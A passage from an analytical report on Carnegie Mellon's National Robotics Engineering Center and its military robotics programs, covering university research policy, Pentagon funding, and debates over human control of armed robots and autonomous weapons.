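PublicSource named NREC as one of these units in 2018. As of October 2025, however, CMU's published policy listed only the Mellon Institute and the Software Engineering Institute. NREC also fits the definition poorly because it is part of the Robotics Institute, which trains doctoral students. The president can designate more units after consulting faculty bodies, so CMU may have added NREC without updating the text. If it has not added NREC, the policy does not allow NREC to do classified research.

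The policy protects open publication, which has little to do with what protesters object to. A robot with a machine gun can be unclassified, and CMU and BAE showed Gladiator to the public in 2005 with a congressman present. In unclear cases, the university is supposed to weigh a project's benefit to knowledge and society against any damage to the open climate for research. The policy doesn't mention harm to people outside the university. This fits what two students concluded from their 2018 meeting with Gary Fedder, that his office does not judge the morality of research.

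The policy requires the University Research Council to review a list of all restricted projects each year, with titles, sponsors and amounts, and to send a written report to the faculty and student senates. But Gladiator would probably not have been on the list. Under the policy, classified projects are also expected to remain "a small fraction" of the work in any unit, which seems hard to reconcile with PublicSource's report that much of the work at the Software Engineering Institute is classified.

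### The PAX study

*Conflicted intelligence* (Beck, Beenes and Kayser, 2020) examines universities' military ties. It was published by PAX, a Dutch peace organization that co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The three entries under "Risky research" are CMU, Imperial College London, and a joint project of two Australian universities on making autonomous weapons behave ethically. To be included, a project had to combine close military collaboration with technology relevant to lethal autonomous weapons, such as cameras, laser scanners, software that identifies objects, or key parts for robots. PAX says such projects could contribute to these weapons, perhaps unintentionally.

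The entry on CMU is entirely about the task force at NREC. It covers the refusal to endorse a ban, the students' protest in the campus newspaper and the link to Project Maven, and it describes the task force as "likely" to be at the forefront of applying AI to weapons. All of this comes from press and Army reports, and the last claim repeats NEXTpittsburgh almost word for word, so it isn't an independent assessment. The entry doesn't mention Gladiator or Black Knight. The criteria are so broad that an Army-funded laboratory for self-driving trucks could meet them, although Beck and colleagues count navigation among the less controversial military uses.

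They ask more specifically that universities promise publicly not to contribute to lethal autonomous weapons and publish a policy on which AI technology they will and won't develop. They also want an ethics committee to assess each new project, contracts with defense ministries and arms makers to forbid the use of the results in such weapons, and staff to know what their technology is for. The study's model is KAIST, a South Korean university. It opened a research center with the arms maker Hanwha Systems in 2018, and more than 50 AI and robotics researchers announced a boycott. They ended it once KAIST promised not to develop autonomous weapons.

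Kerwin's 2024 statement sounds stricter than anything PAX asked for, because it rules out weapons research altogether. But he didn't define the term, and a statement to a reporter isn't binding like a contract. A contract clause would have its own problem, because software that recognizes a tank works the same way whether a person or a machine then decides to fire. Beck and colleagues themselves warn that militaries may adapt research for purposes the university did not foresee.

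### Leaving it to the faculty

CMU prefers to leave decisions about defense work to individuals. Jahanian said in 2019 that faculty could opt out of work that troubled them, and Kerwin said in 2024 that they choose whether to seek defense money. Illah Nourbakhsh keeps military money out of his laboratory, which designs technology for communities. He told PublicSource that he would rather invent things "you hope get used" than things you hope nobody will ever need. Murray supports building the task force's tools, but he said at its launch that the best outcome would be never having to use them.

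Yet he opposes a university rule, since other research can do harm too. In 2018 he was more worried about AI concentrating power in corporations and governments than about robots making life-and-death decisions. A ban on Pentagon money would stop the artificial lung but allow a surveillance system that a private company paid for. That is a good argument against sorting research by who funds it, but a weaker one against PAX's proposal to examine each project for its possible uses. Universities already review experiments on human subjects rather than leaving the decision to each professor's conscience.

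Faculty choice also gives some people more freedom than others, as Nourbakhsh acknowledges. An engineer at NREC, which depends on contracts, probably has less freedom to refuse work than a professor who runs a laboratory. People in the countries where the Army might use the technology don't get a choice.

Emelia Probasco, the Georgetown researcher and veteran, defends universities' involvement more directly. Probasco told PublicSource that if they withdrew from defense research, the situation "might be much worse", because a democracy needs people who disagree loudly and present their evidence in public. This argument is persuasive when the work is open, but less so for the Maven project, which nobody on campus could debate until a reporter wrote about it. Probasco also said that much defense money goes to work far removed from weapons, which is truer of CMU as a whole than of NREC.

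### Where the defense money goes

Most of the Pentagon's money at CMU goes to the Software Engineering Institute. In June 2025 the Department of Defense renewed the institute's contract until June 2030 for up to $1.5 billion, according to ClearanceJobs' *Department of Defense Contracts Valued at $7.5 Million and Above*. The department committed only $416,000 on signing. In fiscal 2024 the institute took in $148.8 million from grants and contracts, Higher Ed Dive reported.

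CMU as a whole spent nearly $200 million of Pentagon research money in fiscal 2022. In fiscal 2017 it spent $172 million directly from the Pentagon and $22 million that came through other institutions, compared with $182 million and $17 million the year before. The total has stayed at around $200 million, so it has fallen after inflation. PublicSource's review in early 2024 found active defense contracts worth about $1.1 billion, including more than $1 billion for the Software Engineering Institute, and about $121 million more in active grants. In March 2019 the Army Research Laboratory announced a $72 million agreement for CMU to lead several universities in publishable AI research, according to Campus Technology's *Carnegie Mellon, Army Research Laboratory Partner for AI Research* (2019). It's unclear how far this overlaps with the contract of up to $70 million for the task force.

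NREC's share of CMU's Pentagon funding is not public. Its budget, including civilian work, was a little over $30 million in 2024, or about a fifth of the Software Engineering Institute's revenue. Even if the military had supplied all of it, that would equal only about 15 percent of the Pentagon money CMU spent in 2022. NREC matters to this debate much more for what it has built than for its size.

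### National security in 2026

Early in 2026 CMU faced the opposite criticism. CBS News' *Carnegie Mellon University among schools Pentagon may block from tuition reimbursement* reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had accused a group of universities, including CMU, of bias against the military. Aiken's *Pentagon to cancel military fellowships at Carnegie Mellon* reported that he then cancelled fellowships for officers at CMU and 21 other institutions. The change was to affect five military students at CMU from fall 2026, and anyone already enrolled could finish their course. Spokesman Chuck Carney replied that the decision did not affect research, and pointed to the university's courses for more than 1,300 senior officers, its AI and robotics training for soldiers and sailors, and the 150 AI-trained Army personnel in the region.

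The pressure gave CMU a reason to stress its loyalty, but it had started using the new language earlier. In a 2025 exhibitor's profile, CMU presented NREC and the Software Engineering Institute together as its applied research for national security. Its web page *Military Education and Workforce Preparation* refers to a constant "need to maintain a decisive edge", the same phrase Esper had used about the battlefield at NREC in 2019. CMU's *Building Mission-ready Technology and Talent* describes systems for settings where "speed, reliability and human judgement matter", but doesn't specify which decisions a human should make.

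In July 2026 CMU took part in a defense summit at the Army War College in Carlisle, Pennsylvania. Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, praised CMU's support in robotics and AI and hoped for more of it, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Advances Defense Manufacturing and Military Education* (2026). At the summit, NREC and Carnegie Foundry, a Pittsburgh firm that sets up companies, announced a plan to help American manufacturers make drones faster. Their first partners, ViDARR and Envision Technology, already supply drones to the Department of War. The plan draws on more than $50 million that CMU has invested in robotics, manufacturing and facilities for bringing technology to market.

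NREC will help develop robots, inspection systems and tests that drone makers can install in their own factories. The partners plan to start with drones and later move on to ground and maritime vehicles. Carnegie Mellon's announcement opens with a photograph of a drone in wildfire smoke, and its text begins with how drone warfare has changed modern conflict. The work is very different from the surgeons and safer cars Thomas mentioned, though it isn't weapons research in the narrow sense, and the announcement doesn't specify whether any of the drones carry weapons.

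## Whether a human stays in control of an armed robot

An armed robot can let a soldier shoot from a safer place, or it can be a step toward a machine that kills by itself. The difference is who decides to fire, and NREC's leaders have said very little about that in public.

### What NREC's leaders have said

In November 2006, John Bares, then NREC's director, told ScienCentral News that machines like Crusher were for "assisting the troops in the field and protecting them", "rather than replacing them". In the same piece, which Greener Magazine reprinted as *Crusher robot* (2006), he said Crusher might carry weapons to protect itself, but he didn't promise that a person would fire them. A robot that assists troops could still fire without a person's approval, and self-defense gives designers an unusually good reason to automate, because an operator may react too slowly. The Navy's Phalanx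 gun, which defends ships against incoming attacks, already fires by itself once the crew turns it on. It can detect an object at ten miles, identify it as an attack at five and destroy it at two, according to TribLIVE's *Militaries' growing use of ground robots raises ethics concerns*.

That 2013 article was about robots that kill, but it quoted Tony Stentz, by then NREC's director, only on driving. If you want a vehicle that can go anywhere safely, he said, "there are an awful lot of 'anywheres' if you add them up". In a 2008 article for the trade magazine Military & Aerospace Electronics, Howard quoted him on a similar problem, which was that Crusher's sensors could not detect a rock inside very tall grass. A person lying in the grass might have been just as hard for them to detect.

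According to Carnegie Mellon, Gladiator's lead scientist, Dimi Apostolopoulos, said in 2005 that the program could change "the way demanding and perilous missions are carried out". Steve DiAntonio, who ran business development, told AFCEA in March 2008 that techniques for robots to learn from their mistakes would dominate the next ten years, but neither remark was about firing weapons.

Herman Herman, NREC's current director, co-wrote the 2008 paper on Black Knight. Its abstract mentions soldiers using the vehicle's sensors to locate and track targets, but the control modes it lists are for movement. Neither Herman nor Apostolopoulos, now NREC's program director, is known to have said who should fire an armed robot's weapons, though reporters may never have asked them.

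NREC gave a practical reason for keeping people involved. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Teleoperation Booth*, about a remote-driving system that NREC tested on Crusher, describes full autonomy as "not yet at the point where it can be used on the battlefield". This reason concerns driving, and better software would remove it. Colonel Lee Fetterman, who worked on training and doctrine for the Army's Future Combat Systems, gave a reason that would still apply: "Men should decide to kill other men, not machines." Sharkey quotes him approvingly in *Killing Made Easy*. Fetterman spoke for the customer, and no similar statement from NREC is known.

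### How the guns were to be fired

In November 2003, Marines at Camp Lejeune in North Carolina tested early Gladiators in riot-control exercises, with weapons that shot rubber pellets at dummy targets. According to *Rise of the Machines* (Rhodes, 2003), the operator used a hand-held controller and could be up to four kilometers away, watching live video from the vehicle on a color screen. NREC's own prototype, which came later, also had a hand-held controller.

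*Future and present meet in unmanned ground vehicles* (Walton, 2003) says that the operator would use that hand-held controller to direct both the vehicle and its payloads, including machine guns, so a Marine was supposed to fire. Defense Industry Daily's *USMC Gladiators to Pack a SWARM* reports that the remote-controlled weapon mount came from Thales UK, which won a competition run by General Dynamics. The article also says that Gladiator was "eventually intended to operate autonomously", but it is unclear whether this was meant to include the gun.

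A display at the commander's station in a Bradley showed the position of Black Knight's gun and turret. The turret could also "slew to a cue", meaning it swung around to face whatever the commander pointed a separate viewer at. This automated part of the aiming, but Defense Update mentions no automatic firing.

Crusher's operator workstation combined mission planning, monitoring and "payload operation", according to Howard, so the design let a person control whatever the vehicle carried. Crusher had a .50-caliber machine gun on top when the Army tested it at Fort Bliss, Texas, according to Caldwell's *Unmanned Ground Vehicle Tested At Fort Bliss*. That gun may have been real, unlike the simulated one that DefenseTech described at the unveiling, but there is no evidence that Crusher could choose a target.

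### One attack in five steps

Suppose a platoon comes under fire from a farmhouse two kilometers away and sends an armed robot. The robot has to drive to where it can see the house. Then a person or the robot has to search the windows and yard, identify a figure as a fighter, decide to attack, and fire the gun.

| Step | Remote-controlled, like Gladiator | Self-driving, like an armed Crusher | Self-driving and picks targets |
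|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Marine, with some help avoiding obstacles | Software, along a route to a goal the soldier sets | Software |
| Searching | Marine, through the camera | Soldier, through the cameras | Software |
| Identifying | Marine | Soldier | Software |
| Deciding | Marine | Soldier | Software |
| Firing | Marine presses the trigger | Soldier presses the trigger | Software sends the signal |

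A robot becomes a lethal autonomous weapon when it can attack without a human's approval. Suppose a robot uses software to drive to a farmhouse, spot a man at the window and label him a fighter. If it then waits for a soldier to approve the attack, there is still a human in the loop. If it instead starts a ten-second countdown that the soldier can cancel, the human is only on the loop, and the robot counts as a lethal autonomous weapon because it will attack if the soldier does nothing.

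Approval can also become a formality. If one soldier supervises four robots and each flags two people a minute, the soldier has to decide eight times a minute, or once every 7.5 seconds. That would meet the definition of a human in the loop, but not the campaigners' standard of meaningful human control, since nobody can work out what is happening in a farmhouse in 7.5 seconds. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield and a spokesperson for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, thinks military plans lead toward this problem. He argues in *Killing Made Easy* that the Army wanted one soldier to launch attacks by many robots, and that one soldier can't steer several at once.

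### When the link fails

Jamming fills a radio link with noise, so video and commands no longer get through. A Gladiator-type robot is then cut off from the person who does all five steps, and the safest thing it can do is stop and hold fire. A Crusher-type robot could drive home or continue along its route, but nobody could approve a shot. Only the third type could keep fighting, which gives an army that expects jamming a strong reason to want it.

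It is unclear what Gladiator, Black Knight or Crusher did when they lost the link to their operators. According to *6.4 Research Assignment Control Station Analysis* (Riccio, 2016), a student's summary of the engineers' paper, a safety officer in a separate vehicle could send Black Knight a stop command over a dedicated wireless connection. But an enemy might jam both connections, so it would be safer if the gun worked only while it kept receiving a signal from the operator.

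The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons also covers this case. It requires designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles to ensure that, if communications fail, the weapon doesn't select and attack targets that an authorized operator hadn't already selected. Under that rule, the robot at the farmhouse could finish an attack that a soldier had approved before the jamming began, but it couldn't choose a new target.

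People can lose control of a robot even when the radio works. In 2007 the Army sent three small armed robots called SWORDS to Iraq, where they apparently never fought. Sharkey writes that Kevin Fahey, an Army official, explained this by saying the gun had started to move when it shouldn't have. At Camp Lejeune, someone disabled a Gladiator's gun by running up to the robot and disconnecting its ammunition belt.

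### Fighters, civilians and proportion

The laws of war require attackers to aim only at combatants (the principle of distinction). They also forbid attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage (the principle of proportionality). Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, argues that machines cannot comply with either principle.

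Sharkey gives three reasons to doubt that robots can tell civilians from combatants. First, sensors may detect a human being but can't tell much else about them. Second, programmers have no usable definition of a civilian, because the 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense and a 1977 protocol defines civilians as people who aren't combatants. Third, machines lack a soldier's understanding of the situation. An armed man at a farmhouse window might be a farmer holding a hunting rifle. Sharkey's own examples, given elsewhere, are children forced to carry empty rifles and insurgents burying their dead.

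Sharkey separates an easy proportionality problem from a hard one. The easy problem is limiting the harm an attack does. Software can help with this, for example by helping to choose a bomb that would kill 50 children at a nearby school instead of 200. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all. There is no agreed scale for weighing children's lives against a military gain, so Sharkey wants a commander to make that judgment and be accountable for it.

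The argument about sensors has weakened. In 2012 Sharkey thought that machines might achieve limited visual discrimination, in narrow circumstances, within fifty years. By 2019 the Army's task force at NREC was developing software to recognize military vehicles. Such software generally learns from labeled examples, so nobody has to write a definition of a tank. But recognizing that someone is surrendering is much harder, and people would still have to agree on which examples to label "civilian". The argument about proportionality has held up better because it never depended on how well machines can see.

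Human control doesn't guarantee good judgment either. Sharkey (2009), in *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality*, recounts a 2002 strike in Afghanistan in which CIA drone operators mistook a man for Osama bin Laden and killed three people. Later reports identified them as local men collecting scrap metal. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, thinks that robots might eventually behave better than soldiers. Part of Arkin's proposed design is a number called guilt, which rises each time the system registers an ethical violation:

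$$\text{if } V_{guilt} > Max_{guilt}, \text{ then } P_{l\text{-}ethical} = \varnothing$$

Once the robot's guilt level passes the maximum, it has no lethal actions left to choose from and stops firing. Sharkey compares this to a thermostat and points out that the robot relies on people to tell it that a violation has occurred. He is right that this isn't a conscience, but it could still be a useful cutoff after a mistake. Whether robots would make fewer mistakes than soldiers is a separate question.

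Peter Asaro, co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, told TribLIVE that being able to tell civilians from combatants doesn't settle whether it is appropriate to kill, even when the target is lawful. Better technology wouldn't answer this objection. Anyone who wants a ban on autonomous weapons for this reason alone has to accept that more civilians may die if machines prove more accurate than people.

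### Crusher and the software change

Sharkey's 2009 paper mentions Crusher while discussing plans to take humans out of the loop, so that robots can find and destroy targets on their own. It lists Crusher among the "autonomous ground vehicles" that already exist. Crusher does drive autonomously, but many readers will conclude that it also picks targets. *Killing Made Easy* repeats the passage almost word for word. The Irish republican newspaper *An Phoblacht* went further in *Killer robots* (2013), an article about Sharkey's campaign, by calling Crusher a "fully-autonomous ground combat vehicle". That was the newspaper's description, not Sharkey's, but both the article and his paper blur the difference between autonomous driving and autonomous targeting.

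Confusion about whether a human stays in control is understandable. In 2006 Scientific American wrote that the ultimate goal was for military robots to complete missions themselves, including as sentries. It didn't specify whether a robot sentry would shoot an intruder or just raise the alarm.

The campaigners' best reply is that the distinction may not last, because a self-driving vehicle with a gun needs only new software to start choosing targets. Sharkey made a related point in 2012, warning that arming an autonomous robot would be a "relatively simple add-on" once the other technology exists. His precedent was the Predator drone, which the US military armed in 2001. In the U.S. Army's *Remote lethality*, an Army engineer named Testa said that existing remote-controlled guns could easily be made to aim and engage by themselves, but that doctrine and the limits of sensors kept people at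 the controls.

The strength of the reply depends on what the software has to do. A program that shoots at anything warm and moving would be fairly easy to write, but one that can tell a fighter from a civilian is hard, as Sharkey insists. This makes the reply more worrying, since the easier program is the indiscriminate one. But the reply applies equally to a remote-controlled gun on a vehicle that can't drive itself, so it is a weak argument against autonomous driving in particular. Autonomous driving adds the ability to reach a target without a link to an operator.

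The two kinds of software can also come from different sources. *Wingman is first step toward weaponized robotics* (Udvare, 2018) describes the driving software and the weapon system on the Army's Wingman, an armed Humvee, as separate subsystems. Progress on one doesn't automatically bring progress on the other, though an army that has both can connect them.

### Who can enforce a human decision

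NREC probably has little say in how a prototype is used after handing it over. Black Knight was BAE's vehicle, and no known contract term let NREC veto changes to its firing controls. Soldiers can also repurpose a robot. One American unit loaded MARCbots, small robots for inspecting the undersides of cars, with Claymore mines and sent them after insurgents hiding in alleys. Soldiers set off the mines, so the robots weren't targeting autonomously, but their official purpose didn't prevent their use as weapons.

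The United States reviews its weapons for compliance with the laws of war. Sharkey points out that this kind of review has a gap, because a self-driving robot isn't a weapon until someone arms it. By then most of the development may be over.

That leaves mainly the Pentagon's own policy, Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012 and updated on January 25, 2023 (Fortune, 2023). Both versions require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't ban lethal autonomous weapons, but some of them need special approval from senior officials. Developers must also reduce the risk of unintended attacks and hacking.

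The policy's word "appropriate" could mean that a soldier approves every shot, or that a commander decides where and when to switch the weapon on. Paul Scharre, who helped write the policy, defended it to New Hampshire Public Radio (2016) by saying that a decision is hard to define. "Does a torpedo make a decision?" he asked. Supporters of a ban think the policy is too permissive and want it to require meaningful human control.

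Testa described a stricter practice, saying that remote weapons will "always require real-time manned supervision" of what they aim at, what they engage and when they fire. A directive that required this would give campaigners much of what they want. But Testa's statement is one engineer's account, and the Pentagon can change its own policy.

A supplier can try to set limits itself, as the AI company Anthropic did when it sought assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. But in the dispute that followed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). NREC depends on contracts, so it would probably have less bargaining power than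 Anthropic.
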